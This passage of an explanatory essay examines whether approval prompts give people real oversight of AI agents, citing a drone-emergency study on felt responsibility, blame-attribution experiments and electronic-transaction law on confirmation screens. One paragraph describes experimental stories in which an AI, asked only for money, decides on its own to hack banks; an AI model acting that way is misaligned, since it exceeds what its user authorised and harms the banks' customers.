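If the manager approves the email, the manager can no longer say that the agent sent it alone, but may not feel responsible for it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Of six possible actions, an AI left six, four, two or one available and greyed out the rest. The last emergency always ended in a crash.

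People with only one action to choose from felt less morally responsible than people with two, four or six, and there was no detectable difference among those three groups. The one-action screen resembles a confirmation prompt, because people could accept the AI's choice or reject it. Few rejected it, probably because doing nothing wouldn't save the drone.

A manager can prevent the mistake by refusing the email, so an approval prompt offers a more meaningful choice than that screen did. But if the manager can only approve or refuse, without seeing or correcting the price, the approval may feel like a formality. Faas and colleagues argue that a choice shouldn't count as human oversight if it can't improve the outcome.

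Other people may judge the manager differently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which people judged stories about a human and an AI who made money by hacking banks. When one told the other to hack the banks, participants blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. When one asked only for money and the other decided to hack, participants blamed whoever did the hacking. Approval falls between these cases, since the agent chooses the action and the user authorises it. The experiments didn't test approval, so they can't show how observers would divide the blame for the €12,400 email.

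A confirmation step can also have legal consequences. According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), 49 American states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under Arizona's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent may be able to undo the mistake's effect. The conditions include that the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake and that they report it promptly. A comment published with Colorado's version, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110*, gives a "confirmation screen" as an example of such a chance.

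Suppose a customer mistakenly tells a shop's ordering agent to buy 100 chairs instead of 10. The customer may be able to undo the mistake if the agent never showed them the order for confirmation, but probably not if they saw it and clicked "confirm". Stanford Law School advises companies to build in confirmation steps partly because they reduce the companies' liability and help define when a transaction becomes final.

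The rule helps less when a person's own agent makes the mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* warns that agents could bind their users to contracts without human oversight, and presents the chance to correct an error as an important exception. But Arizona's wording covers a person's own error when dealing with another party's agent. A manager whose agent quoted the wrong price would need a different legal argument.

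For the customer with the chairs, the exception depends on whether the agent offered a chance to correct the order, not on whether the customer read the screen. If the customer clicks through a confirmation step without reading it, that step can therefore protect the company and still leave the customer with 90 unwanted chairs.
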